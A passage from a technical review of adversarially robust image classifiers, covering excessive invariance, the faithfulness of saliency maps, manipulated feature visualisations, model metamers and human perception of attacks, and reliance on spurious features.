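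Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault largely to the standard loss function, which does not encourage a network to use further clues once one is enough to predict the label. To test this, they added a clue to the MNIST digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the class. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures but got 73.8% wrong when the pixel was missing. In another version, each class had its own type of background texture. When they paired textures and digits at random, the error rate rose from zero to 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. A modified loss, which penalises the network for leaving information about the class in the outputs it does not use for classification, reduced the errors of their reversible network from 57.1% to 34.7% on the first version and from 73.7% to 60.0% on the second.

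None of these networks was trained to be robust, so robust training cannot be the only cause of excessive invariance. But adversarial training would not necessarily prevent it. Perturbations within the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 leave a black pixel distinguishable from a white one, so a robust network could still use the same clue.

Robust training seems to make a network less likely to represent different-looking pictures as the same. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, pictures that matched a robust network's representation of a target also came to look like the target. This doesn't show that the network's labels improve in the same way, because a network can represent a change internally and still give the same label.

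### The trade-off on handwritten digits

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that alter a picture's true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why this can happen. For a picture x with label y, they define the size of the smallest change that would make people give it a different label:

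$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Suppose that turning an 8 into a 3 takes a change of size ε\*, while sliding the 8 sideways is a larger change in the same norm. A network trained to withstand only changes smaller than ε\* may still misread the shifted 8, but one that keeps its answer for all changes up to some size above ε\* must call the 3 an 8. A distance measure would avoid this problem if it always put pictures that people label the same closer together than pictures they label differently. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by looking up its nearest labelled neighbour.

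They then made such pictures from 100 MNIST test digits. For each digit, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the researcher on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

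On the program's successful pictures at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people's new labels 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with that same budget never did. At 0.4, which is beyond the second network's training budget, the figures were 51% and 16%. These percentages come from only a few dozen pictures, and the ordinary network also did poorly. But every robust network they tested did worse than the ordinary one, even those trained with budgets below 0.1, and agreement fell as the training budget increased.

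The result for a certified defence is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make their network give the wrong label. On all 100 pictures the program made at that limit, successful or not, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures it matched them 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for pictures where people would no longer accept it.

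A network like this can still do well on the test set, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a variant of the MIT group's worked example. The true label depends on a coordinate of size 1/2. Suppose a second coordinate, of size 1, matches the label 95% of the time in the tidy dataset that researchers collect but only 50.5% of the time elsewhere. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the first coordinate but not the second, so a classifier that uses only the second has a robust accuracy of 95% on the dataset and does little better than guessing outside it. The earlier cow classifier could have used shape just as well, but a budget above 1/2 forces this one to use the wrong clue. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a clue in MNIST, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well there and remains predictive under a budget of 0.4.

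If this explanation is right, more varied training images should help. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often. With large perturbation budgets, however, they still did worse than an undefended network.

MNIST is an extreme case, since a budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image task on which researchers had achieved strong robustness, and they expect the trade-off to appear elsewhere as networks improve. For ImageNet they give only an illustration, which replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. This change has an ℓ2 size of 19, far above the training budgets of 1 to 5 in the superposition experiments. The problem may already be closer on CIFAR-10, because a network that scored much above the estimated ceiling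 of about 90% would have to ignore some changes that people notice.

### Necessary, useful or sufficient

Defenders of robust training can reply that they never offered robustness as proof of human-like perception. The original papers mostly support this reply. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the norm budget as a toy problem, and Mądry and colleagues treated it as provisional. Ilyas and colleagues' argument implies that removing non-robust features is necessary for faithful explanations but not sufficient. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior, which is a still weaker claim. Later writers are sometimes less careful, as when Lunk and colleagues infer interpretability from perceptual alignment.

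The claim that robustness is necessary also holds only in some cases. It is plausible for changes that people cannot see, although Gilmer and colleagues point out that small perturbations can also fool people who have little time to look. It is false for budgets above ε\*, where a network has to change some of its answers to match people's. ε\* also differs from picture to picture, while benchmarks use the same budget for all of them. Even if robustness is necessary, that is a reason to reject networks that lack it, but no reason to think that a network with 73% robust accuracy processes images more as people do than one with 65%.

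The claim that robustness is a useful prior is easier to defend, because it requires only that robust training tends to move a network's features towards the ones people use. Manheim and Garrabrant's account is compatible with this, since an intervention can improve the goal even as it weakens the proxy. Tramèr and colleagues' digits are evidence against the claim for one kind of change, while the transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits is evidence for it. Robust accuracy cannot settle the question, because training optimised for it. A fairer test would be to ask people what they see in pictures that a robust network treats as alike.

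## Does a readable gradient map explain a decision?

Researchers have also tested explanations directly, and much of this work concerns saliency maps. A map can look right to a person without being faithful to the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, calls a map faithful if it marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others. People need to run an experiment on the network to find out whether a map meets this definition.

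### Maps that survive when the learning is erased

If a map explains what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, randomizing its weights one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. The plain gradient changed. But guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout, and still showed the outline of a bird when all the weights were random.

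Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit. Maps like these depend mainly on the picture, and the team got very similar ones from an edge detector, which uses no network.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the picture have a related problem. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient over pictures between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies the average by the real picture. When the researchers randomised the top layers, the signed values in this map lost almost all correlation with the original ones, but the bird remained visible because the averaged gradient was still multiplied by the picture.

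*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of such tests depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked that object for trained networks and gave a visibly different map for random ones. In a picture with a single prominent object, a map may well mark that object whether or not the network has learned anything, so the original test could be too harsh on some methods.

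The plain gradient passes both versions, which is reassuring because most research on robust networks uses it. But passing only shows that the map depends on the weights, and the map could still mark pixels that hardly matter to the decision.

### Do the brightest pixels carry the evidence?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks with a test they call DiffROAR:

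1. Train a network and compute its input gradient for every picture.
2. Rank the colour values in each picture by the size of their gradients.
3. Make two new datasets, one that keeps only the top k% of values in each picture and one that keeps only the bottom k%. Set everything else to zero.
4. Train a new network on each dataset, and subtract the test accuracy of the "bottom" network from that of the "top" network.

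A positive score means the values with large gradients are more useful for classification than those with small gradients. A random ranking would score zero on average.

For ordinarily trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, the score was negative when k was below about 40%, meaning that the brightest parts of their maps were less useful than the darkest. For adversarially trained ResNets, the score was positive and rose with the perturbation budget used in training. Three other architectures showed a similar gap. With k at 20%, they scored roughly −5, 1 and 2 points after ordinary training, and around 15 points after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255. Simple networks trained on house numbers scored above zero even after ordinary training, though well below their adversarially trained counterparts.

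DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the marked pixels, but the original network may have relied on something else. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where they knew which pixels mattered. Each picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 randomly placed above or below a fixed square pattern. Networks classified these pictures with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients marked the pattern as well as the digit, while the robust networks' gradients marked only the digit.

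When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' maps also marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the map for one picture had been marking places where the evidence appears in other pictures. They call this feature leakage, and they proved that it can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified dataset, the evidence sits in one of several possible blocks. The gradient is equally large in every block that might contain the evidence and zero in the others.

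The ordinary gradient correctly shows that the network is sensitive to changes in the square pattern, since drawing part of a digit over it could change the answer. But it is a mistake to infer from the map that the pattern influenced this particular decision. Adversarial training made that inference safer, which is good evidence that robust networks' maps can be more faithful as well as tidier. Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training suppresses the leakage in realistic networks.

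Bhusal and colleagues found a much smaller benefit using a test without retraining. They removed the most strongly marked pixels in steps, filled the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels, and measured how far the network's performance fell. A higher score means a more faithful map. Adversarial training changed the plain gradient's score from 0.22 to 0.21 on small pictures of clothing and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ten ImageNet classes. Integrated gradients improved more on CIFAR-10 (0.42 to 0.49) and ImageNet (0.33 to 0.40), but not on the clothing pictures.

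These scores are hard to compare between networks, because a network that classifies edited pictures poorly will lose accuracy quickly wherever the edits are made. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also warns that the results depend on how much the tester removes at a time and what replaces it. Even so, the small differences in these scores contrast with people's impressions of the same kinds of map. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether plain-gradient maps of clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures made them trust the classification. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. The maps from adversarially trained networks evidently increased people's trust more, with little or no gain in measured faithfulness.

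### The same answer with a different map

An explanation can also change while the network's prediction stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, adapted adversarial attacks to find a perturbation within an ℓ∞ bound that changes the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In one example, the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck" after the attack, but the brightest part of the map had moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

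The test used 512 ImageNet pictures that an ordinary network had classified correctly. Even random changes of eight levels per colour value left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after. The overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, however, so the low overlap overstates the damage from random noise. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more and could move a map's whole focus.

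Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the gradient for this. It correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both pictures, and the sensitivity itself has changed. If S is the score for the predicted class, a small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\;\approx\;H\,\delta,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its map never changes. A deep network can have a flat score but a sharply turning gradient. On CIFAR-10, the directions that most disturbed the map were close to perpendicular to those that most disturbed the prediction. Training a network to resist attacks on its label therefore need not protect its map.

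Shah and colleagues also point out that stability and faithfulness don't always go together. A method that draws the same map for every picture is perfectly stable but explains nothing, and a faithful map of an unstable network has to be unstable too. So when robust training makes a map more stable, it is useful to check whether the network's own use of the picture has also become more stable.

Bhusal and colleagues measured two kinds of map stability in three networks: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra layer that blurs early internal activity. They used 1,000 test pictures per dataset that all three networks had classified correctly. To measure input-side stability, they added random noise that did not change the label and compared the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and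 the blurring layer improved stability further.

For output-side stability, they searched small changes to each picture for the largest value of a ratio, the relative change in the map divided by the change in the network's class scores. A high value means that the map moves a lot while the scores hardly move. By this measure, adversarial training made every kind of map less stable:

| Pictures | Map | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | With blurring layer |
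|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Clothing | Integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Lunk and colleagues cite this as a drawback of adversarial training, but the ratio can rise even when the map becomes steadier. Suppose a small change to a picture alters an ordinary network's map by 40% and its scores by 4, so the ratio is 10. If the same change alters a robust network's map by only 15% and its scores by 1, the ratio is 15. Adversarial training is designed to reduce the change in scores, which is the ratio's denominator. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original value, which inflates tiny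 changes in pixels that were close to zero, and robust maps have many such pixels. The ImageNet rows are weak evidence about robustness in any case, because the adversarially trained network used there classified only 12.2% of attacked pictures correctly.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that most stability tests don't separate a fragile network from a fragile way of drawing maps, because a network may respond very differently to two pictures that look alike to a person. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies made by adding faint random noise. They therefore compare maps only between nearby pictures that get the same label and almost the same score. A test like this could show whether robust networks' maps change more than those of ordinary ones when the answer stays the same, which Bhusal and colleagues' ratio leaves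 uncertain.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

Each saliency map concerns a single picture. To learn what a unit inside a network responds to in general, researchers often use feature visualisations, which are pictures adjusted to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Engstrom and colleagues made such pictures from robust networks.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show anything. They added a small circuit to an ImageNet network, including a detector that tells photographs from the artificial pictures produced during visualisation. One unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but during visualisation the circuit switched to another unit, so the resulting picture showed a doughnut. With a further change, they made the units display the Mona Lisa. When they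 altered every visualisation in the last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%.

Few networks contain such a trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified one. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. But in the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

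They also proved that the pictures that activate a unit most and least reveal very little about its response to any other picture. For neural networks in general, those two extremes don't even allow a reliable guess about whether the response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. That guess becomes possible if the unit's response can change only slowly as the picture changes, and the observer knows the limit on how fast. Robust training pushes networks toward slower change, but it only controls the effect of small changes to the training pictures, which is much weaker than a limit that holds for all pictures.

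Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking visualisations against real photographs, as Engstrom and colleagues did, and suggest using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Comparing a robust network's activity on visualisations and photographs, layer by layer, would be a stronger test of whether its clearer visualisations reflect how it processes photographs.

### What a faithful map leaves out

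Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where a network is sensitive. In BlockMNIST, the robust networks' maps correctly highlighted the digit. But a network could tell 0 from 1 by the closed loop, the width of the shape or the number of bright pixels, and the map would highlight the digit in each case.

Two classifiers can have the same gradient map and still make different decisions. Suppose a picture has two patches, x₁ and x₂, each either bright (+1) or dark (−1). One classifier computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, and each answers "yes" if its result is positive. The first detects whether the patches match, and the second detects whether both are bright. Their gradients are (x₂, x₁) and (1, 1), respectively. Many saliency maps show only the size of the gradient, and such a map marks both patches equally for both classifiers on all four possible pictures. The maps are faithful,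 since both patches affect the result every time. Yet when both patches are dark, the first classifier answers "yes" and the second "no". Nobody could predict this difference from the maps alone, because they don't show how each classifier combines the patches.

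## Do people recognise what robust models respond to?

Saliency maps also do not show whether a network groups pictures as people do. To test this, researchers use a network to make artificial pictures, ask people what they see in them, and compare their answers with the network's. Adversarial training only penalises a network for reacting to changes that people barely notice, so it was not obvious that it would also make the network respond to more of what people do notice.

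### Making a model metamer

A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural one. The name comes from research on colour vision, where metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

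1. Choose a photograph and a stage of the network, and record the activity A of all the units at that stage.
2. Start with a picture of random noise and record its activity A′ at the same stage.
3. Compute the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, without changing the network's weights.
5. Repeat this for 24,000 steps.
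6. Keep the result only if its activity matches the photograph's much better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of pictures, and the network gives both the same label.

Each stage of these networks receives only the output of earlier stages. If two pictures produce the same activity at one stage, the network has discarded whatever distinguishes them, so all later stages will also respond identically and the two pictures will get the same label.

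Suppose a stage of a network recorded only how many pixels of each colour a picture contains. A photograph of a dog and the same pixels in random order would then be metamers, but people would see a dog in one and static in the other. The unrecognisable metamer would show that the network ignores the arrangement of the pixels, which people rely on. Jacobsen and colleagues called this fault excessive invariance, and metamers can locate the stage where it arises.

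A recognisable metamer proves much less. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that copied its input would pass the test perfectly, because the only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. A network's early stages pass largely because they discard little of the input.

### Metamers of ordinary and robust networks

Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as "bear", "chair" and "truck". About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version with different photographs, people classified about 89% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

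For all ten ordinary networks in the main comparison, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Metamers from the final stages were little more recognisable when the networks had learned without labels or had been trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape.

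All five adversarially trained image networks produced metamers that people recognised significantly more often than those of ordinary networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not give this benefit, so the gain depended on the perturbations being adversarial. By contrast, in the experiment on house numbers and handwritten digits, random noise helped almost as much as weak attacks. Randomised smoothing uses much larger noise than the metamer experiment did, so stronger noise might still make metamers more recognisable.

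Feather and colleagues tested whether robust training merely makes a network less sensitive to fine pixel noise. If so, smoother metamers of an ordinary network might be just as easy to recognise. They added a penalty for rough pictures to the search for metamers of AlexNet, an early image network. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, which is evidence against the most sceptical version of the by-product view.

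Late-stage metamers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The scores also overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because a person choosing among 16 icons can often pick the right one from a badly distorted picture.

The effect also appeared in sound. Feather and colleagues made metamers of two networks trained to recognise the middle word in a two-second recording, and people chose the word they heard from a list of 793. Adversarial training on the raw sound wave usually made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Training against changes to the cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the output of the inner ear, helped more. This fits the MIT group's description of robustness as a prior, because the kind of change the networks were trained to withstand affected how human-like they became.

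Other networks were also poor at recognising the metamers that people could not recognise. Across 219 network stages, recognition by people and recognition by other networks were strongly correlated. Much of the difference between an ordinary network and people therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than general to machine vision. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well, which suggests that it removes some of these network-specific differences.

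### More robust networks are not reliably more recognisable

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable ones. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers. But most of this correlation arose because adversarially trained networks tended to score higher on both measures than the other networks did. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099), although both measures varied considerably.

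With only 25 networks, this result is compatible with anything from a slightly negative correlation to one of about 0.6, so robustness and metamer recognisability may still be related. But a higher place on a robustness leaderboard is weak evidence that a model's metamers are more recognisable. The pattern resembles the causal kind of Goodhart effect.

Two modified versions of AlexNet support the same point without adversarial training. Image networks repeatedly shrink their internal maps. Shrinking them without blurring first can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, as happens with thin stripes on a low-resolution screen. LowpassAlexNet reduces this problem by blurring first. VOneAlexNet instead begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, with noise added to their responses during training.

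The two networks were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than the other's. The improvement was mainly at intermediate stages and was small at the final ones. Robust accuracy therefore does not determine how recognisable a network's metamers are.

A network can pass a robustness test and fail a metamer test, or the reverse, because the two tests check different things. A robustness test checks whether the network gives the same label to pictures that look the same to people, while a metamer test checks whether people see the same thing in pictures that are the same to the network.

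Reznik and colleagues found a similar lack of correlation with a different method. Their 17 additional robust ImageNet networks had accuracies of 38.8% to 61.4% under AutoAttack and agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of choices. None of robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or network size significantly predicted agreement with people, with estimated correlations from −0.31 to 0.15. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a modest link, but neither of the two studies, which used different pictures and tasks, found a clear one.

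### How the search affects the verdict

Many different pictures can produce the same activity in a network, so the result of a metamer test depends on which one the search finds. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) compared three search methods in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* One only matches the activity, as Feather and colleagues' main method did. Another also favours smooth, natural-looking pictures. The third, which they introduced, searches for a picture that matches the activity but looks as different as possible from the original.

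People judged only the pictures from the unconstrained search. They saw each result beside the original photograph and the random noise the search started from, and chose which of the two it looked more like. For the other comparisons, the researchers used LPIPS, the automatic measure of perceptual similarity, which ranked the networks much as people did. The table covers four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and its last four columns show how often the result was closer to the photograph than to the noise.

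| Network | Robust accuracy | People, unconstrained | LPIPS, unconstrained | LPIPS, natural-looking | LPIPS, as different as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51% | 96% | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 48% | 39% | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| InceptionV3 | 51% | 82% | 23% | 65% | 3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53% | 99% | 83% | 86% | 1% |

Constraining the search to favour natural-looking pictures can make a network seem more human-like than it is. With the constraint, VGG16's score rises from 0% to 41%, and the scores of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks rise from 0% to between 21% and 27%. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend the unconstrained search for comparing networks. Engstrom and colleagues had made a similar objection to constraints in feature visualisation.

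The last column suggests that even robust networks ignore a great deal that people can see. But its scores need some caution, because the researchers used LPIPS both to make the pictures look different during the search and to judge them afterwards, and people might have judged them less severely. On ImageNet, two of the three robust networks also still scored 11% and 14% in this worst case.

In the table, VGG16 is almost as robust as ResNet-18, but people matched its pictures to the photographs far less often. People scored 95.5% with the robust ImageNet version of VGG16, so VGG16 does not always have this weakness.

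Choosing between a photograph and noise is easy, so Nanda and colleagues also asked people to match the artificial pictures to one of three photographs, where guessing would give about 33%. For robust ImageNet networks, people scored 92–99%, and 88–97% when the three photographs were deliberately similar. For ordinary networks, they scored 33–38%. A robust network's activity near its output evidently preserves enough information for people to tell similar photographs apart. This result is stronger than the one from the 16-way task, but the matching task was also easier, because people could compare the pictures side by side instead of naming an object after a brief glimpse.

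Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for pictures that matched the activity of several networks in turn, to reduce the influence of any one network's peculiarities. Groups of convolutional networks, both ordinary and robust, produced late-stage metamers that other networks recognised well. Groups of robust vision transformers produced metamers that looked natural but that other networks recognised poorly. The study did not test people. Its transformer result is a reason not to rely on other networks as substitutes for human judges, even though they predicted people's answers well in Feather and colleagues' experiments.

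### Attacks that also change what people see

Unlike metamers, which reveal differences that a network ignores, attacks reveal differences that it reacts to, and researchers can test whether people react to them too. The MIT group had noticed that strong attacks on robust networks seemed to turn one animal into another, but judged this only by eye. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested it on 119 people.

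Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. The researchers used PGD to perturb photographs within ℓ2 budgets of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by this measure, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising a photograph.

Perturbations from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand attacks with a budget of 3 had a very large effect on people's answers, while those from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost none. At a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in part of another photograph from the target category, within the same budget, did not have this effect. The attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media,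 where people chose the target category 55% of the time.

The changes that Gaziv and colleagues describe as "wormholes" between human perceptions are large enough to see. A budget of 30, spread evenly, would alter each colour value by about 20 of its 256 levels, and it is ten times the budget used to train the network. Participants may simply have reported, correctly, that the picture now contained parts of another animal. The result is still strong evidence that a robust network responds to features people recognise, because perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network did not change participants' answers.

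It also suggests that the trade-off Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated on handwritten digits applies to photographs, because a network that withstood every change of this size would often disagree with people.

Training strength mattered here too. A network trained with a budget of 1 was less like people than one trained with a budget of 3, and raising the budget to 10 made the perturbations less effective. Even for the best network, perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of another network of the same type.

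*L-WISE* (2024) shows that people can learn from such changes. It used a robust network to choose training pictures by difficulty and to enhance them, and the enhancement faded as training went on. People who learned unfamiliar categories this way were more accurate on unaltered test pictures and finished training sooner. The gain came from the selection and the enhancement together, so it is only partial evidence about the features that the network emphasises.

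#### Why robust networks still disagree with people

These results seem to conflict with Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust networks often label artificial pictures differently from people. Even when all ten people who saw a picture gave the same answer, each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with them only about half the time, so the disagreement did not come from ambiguous pictures.

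Reznik and colleagues argue that the findings are compatible. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural pictures, and their image generator was free to go much further. Pushing a picture towards "dog" can add features that people recognise as a dog's, so a successful attack shows that the network and people share some features. They may still draw the line between "dog" and "lion" in different places, which would explain why they disagree on some pictures.

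The type of robustness may also matter. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks from benchmarks for ℓ∞ attacks. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and found that ℓ∞-trained ones were significantly worse at steering people's answers. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other kinds of robustness.

Their comparison also includes no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether robust training brought the networks closer to people. They cite an earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that did compare robust networks with ordinary ones, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with the robust network. When two robust networks disagreed, however, people often saw nothing recognisable in the resulting pictures.

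Other evidence suggests that robust networks only partly resemble human perception. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites findings that robust networks make different mistakes from people. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used a robust ResNet-50 to alter photographs along its internal features, and adjusted the size of each change until eight participants could only just detect it. Changes based on an early layer had to alter the picture more than those based on later layers before participants noticed them.

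This suggests that the robust network's early features match human vision less well, whereas metamers usually reveal the largest mismatch at late stages. The two tests detect opposite faults. An early layer discards little information, so its metamers look right to people, but it may respond to differences that people miss. The experiment by Kamao and colleagues covers a narrow case, since people saw the pictures in peripheral vision and the changes affected texture statistics that don't depend on position.

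### Predicting what activates a unit

Recognising a picture is easier than understanding the network that produced it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict how individual units would respond, which tests something closer to the third meaning of "explainable".

For each unit, participants saw nine reference pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either photographs or synthetic feature visualisations. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, of which about 76,000 passed all quality checks.

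With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Larger networks and larger training sets did not help. Adversarial training made a substantial difference only with synthetic references. With these, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and better than on every other network except GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. Photographs were still much more useful than synthetic references, even for the robust network.

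This qualifies the MIT group's case. Zimmermann and colleagues confirm that a robust network's visualisations are more informative as well as better looking. But people did not find the units of the one robust network in the study easier to predict from photographs, as they should have if robust training had made each unit respond to a simpler or more familiar feature. Robust training may mainly improve the unusual pictures an optimiser finds, and change the units' responses to ordinary photographs much less.

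An experiment on monkeys found a similar pattern. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 as models of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The two networks predicted the neurons' responses to natural pictures almost equally well. But they differed greatly when the researchers synthesised pictures to raise or lower those responses by set amounts, and the robust network gave precise control. Tests on natural pictures can therefore miss a real difference between networks, so equal scores on them are weaker evidence that the networks' units work alike.

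The 80% score also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks using slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of responses. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. Neither network was adversarially trained, so the advantage of robust visualisations might not hold on the harder test.

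## Do robust models rely on the object or its background?

A feature can be easy to recognise and hard to disturb but still be a poor basis for a prediction. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, describe a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to identify hospitals, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Small changes to the pixels would not hide the token, so adversarial training would do little to stop a network from relying on it.

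Singla and colleagues call a feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, mountains are core for "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". Robust features can be core or spurious, and so can the signal in Srinivas and colleagues' theory, which includes any background that predicts the label.

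Most of the evidence suggests that adversarial training increases a model's reliance on backgrounds, although some researchers had attributed adversarial vulnerability to spurious features, which would suggest that adversarial training reduces reliance on them.

### How an attack makes spurious features useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain this with linear regression, which predicts a number Y as a weighted sum ⟨X, θ⟩ of the features X. In their model, Y depends only on the core features plus some noise, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. With unlimited data, ordinary training puts no weight on the spurious features, because they add no information. An attacker who can change the features by δ, within an ℓp budget of ε, changes the loss to

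$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big],\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

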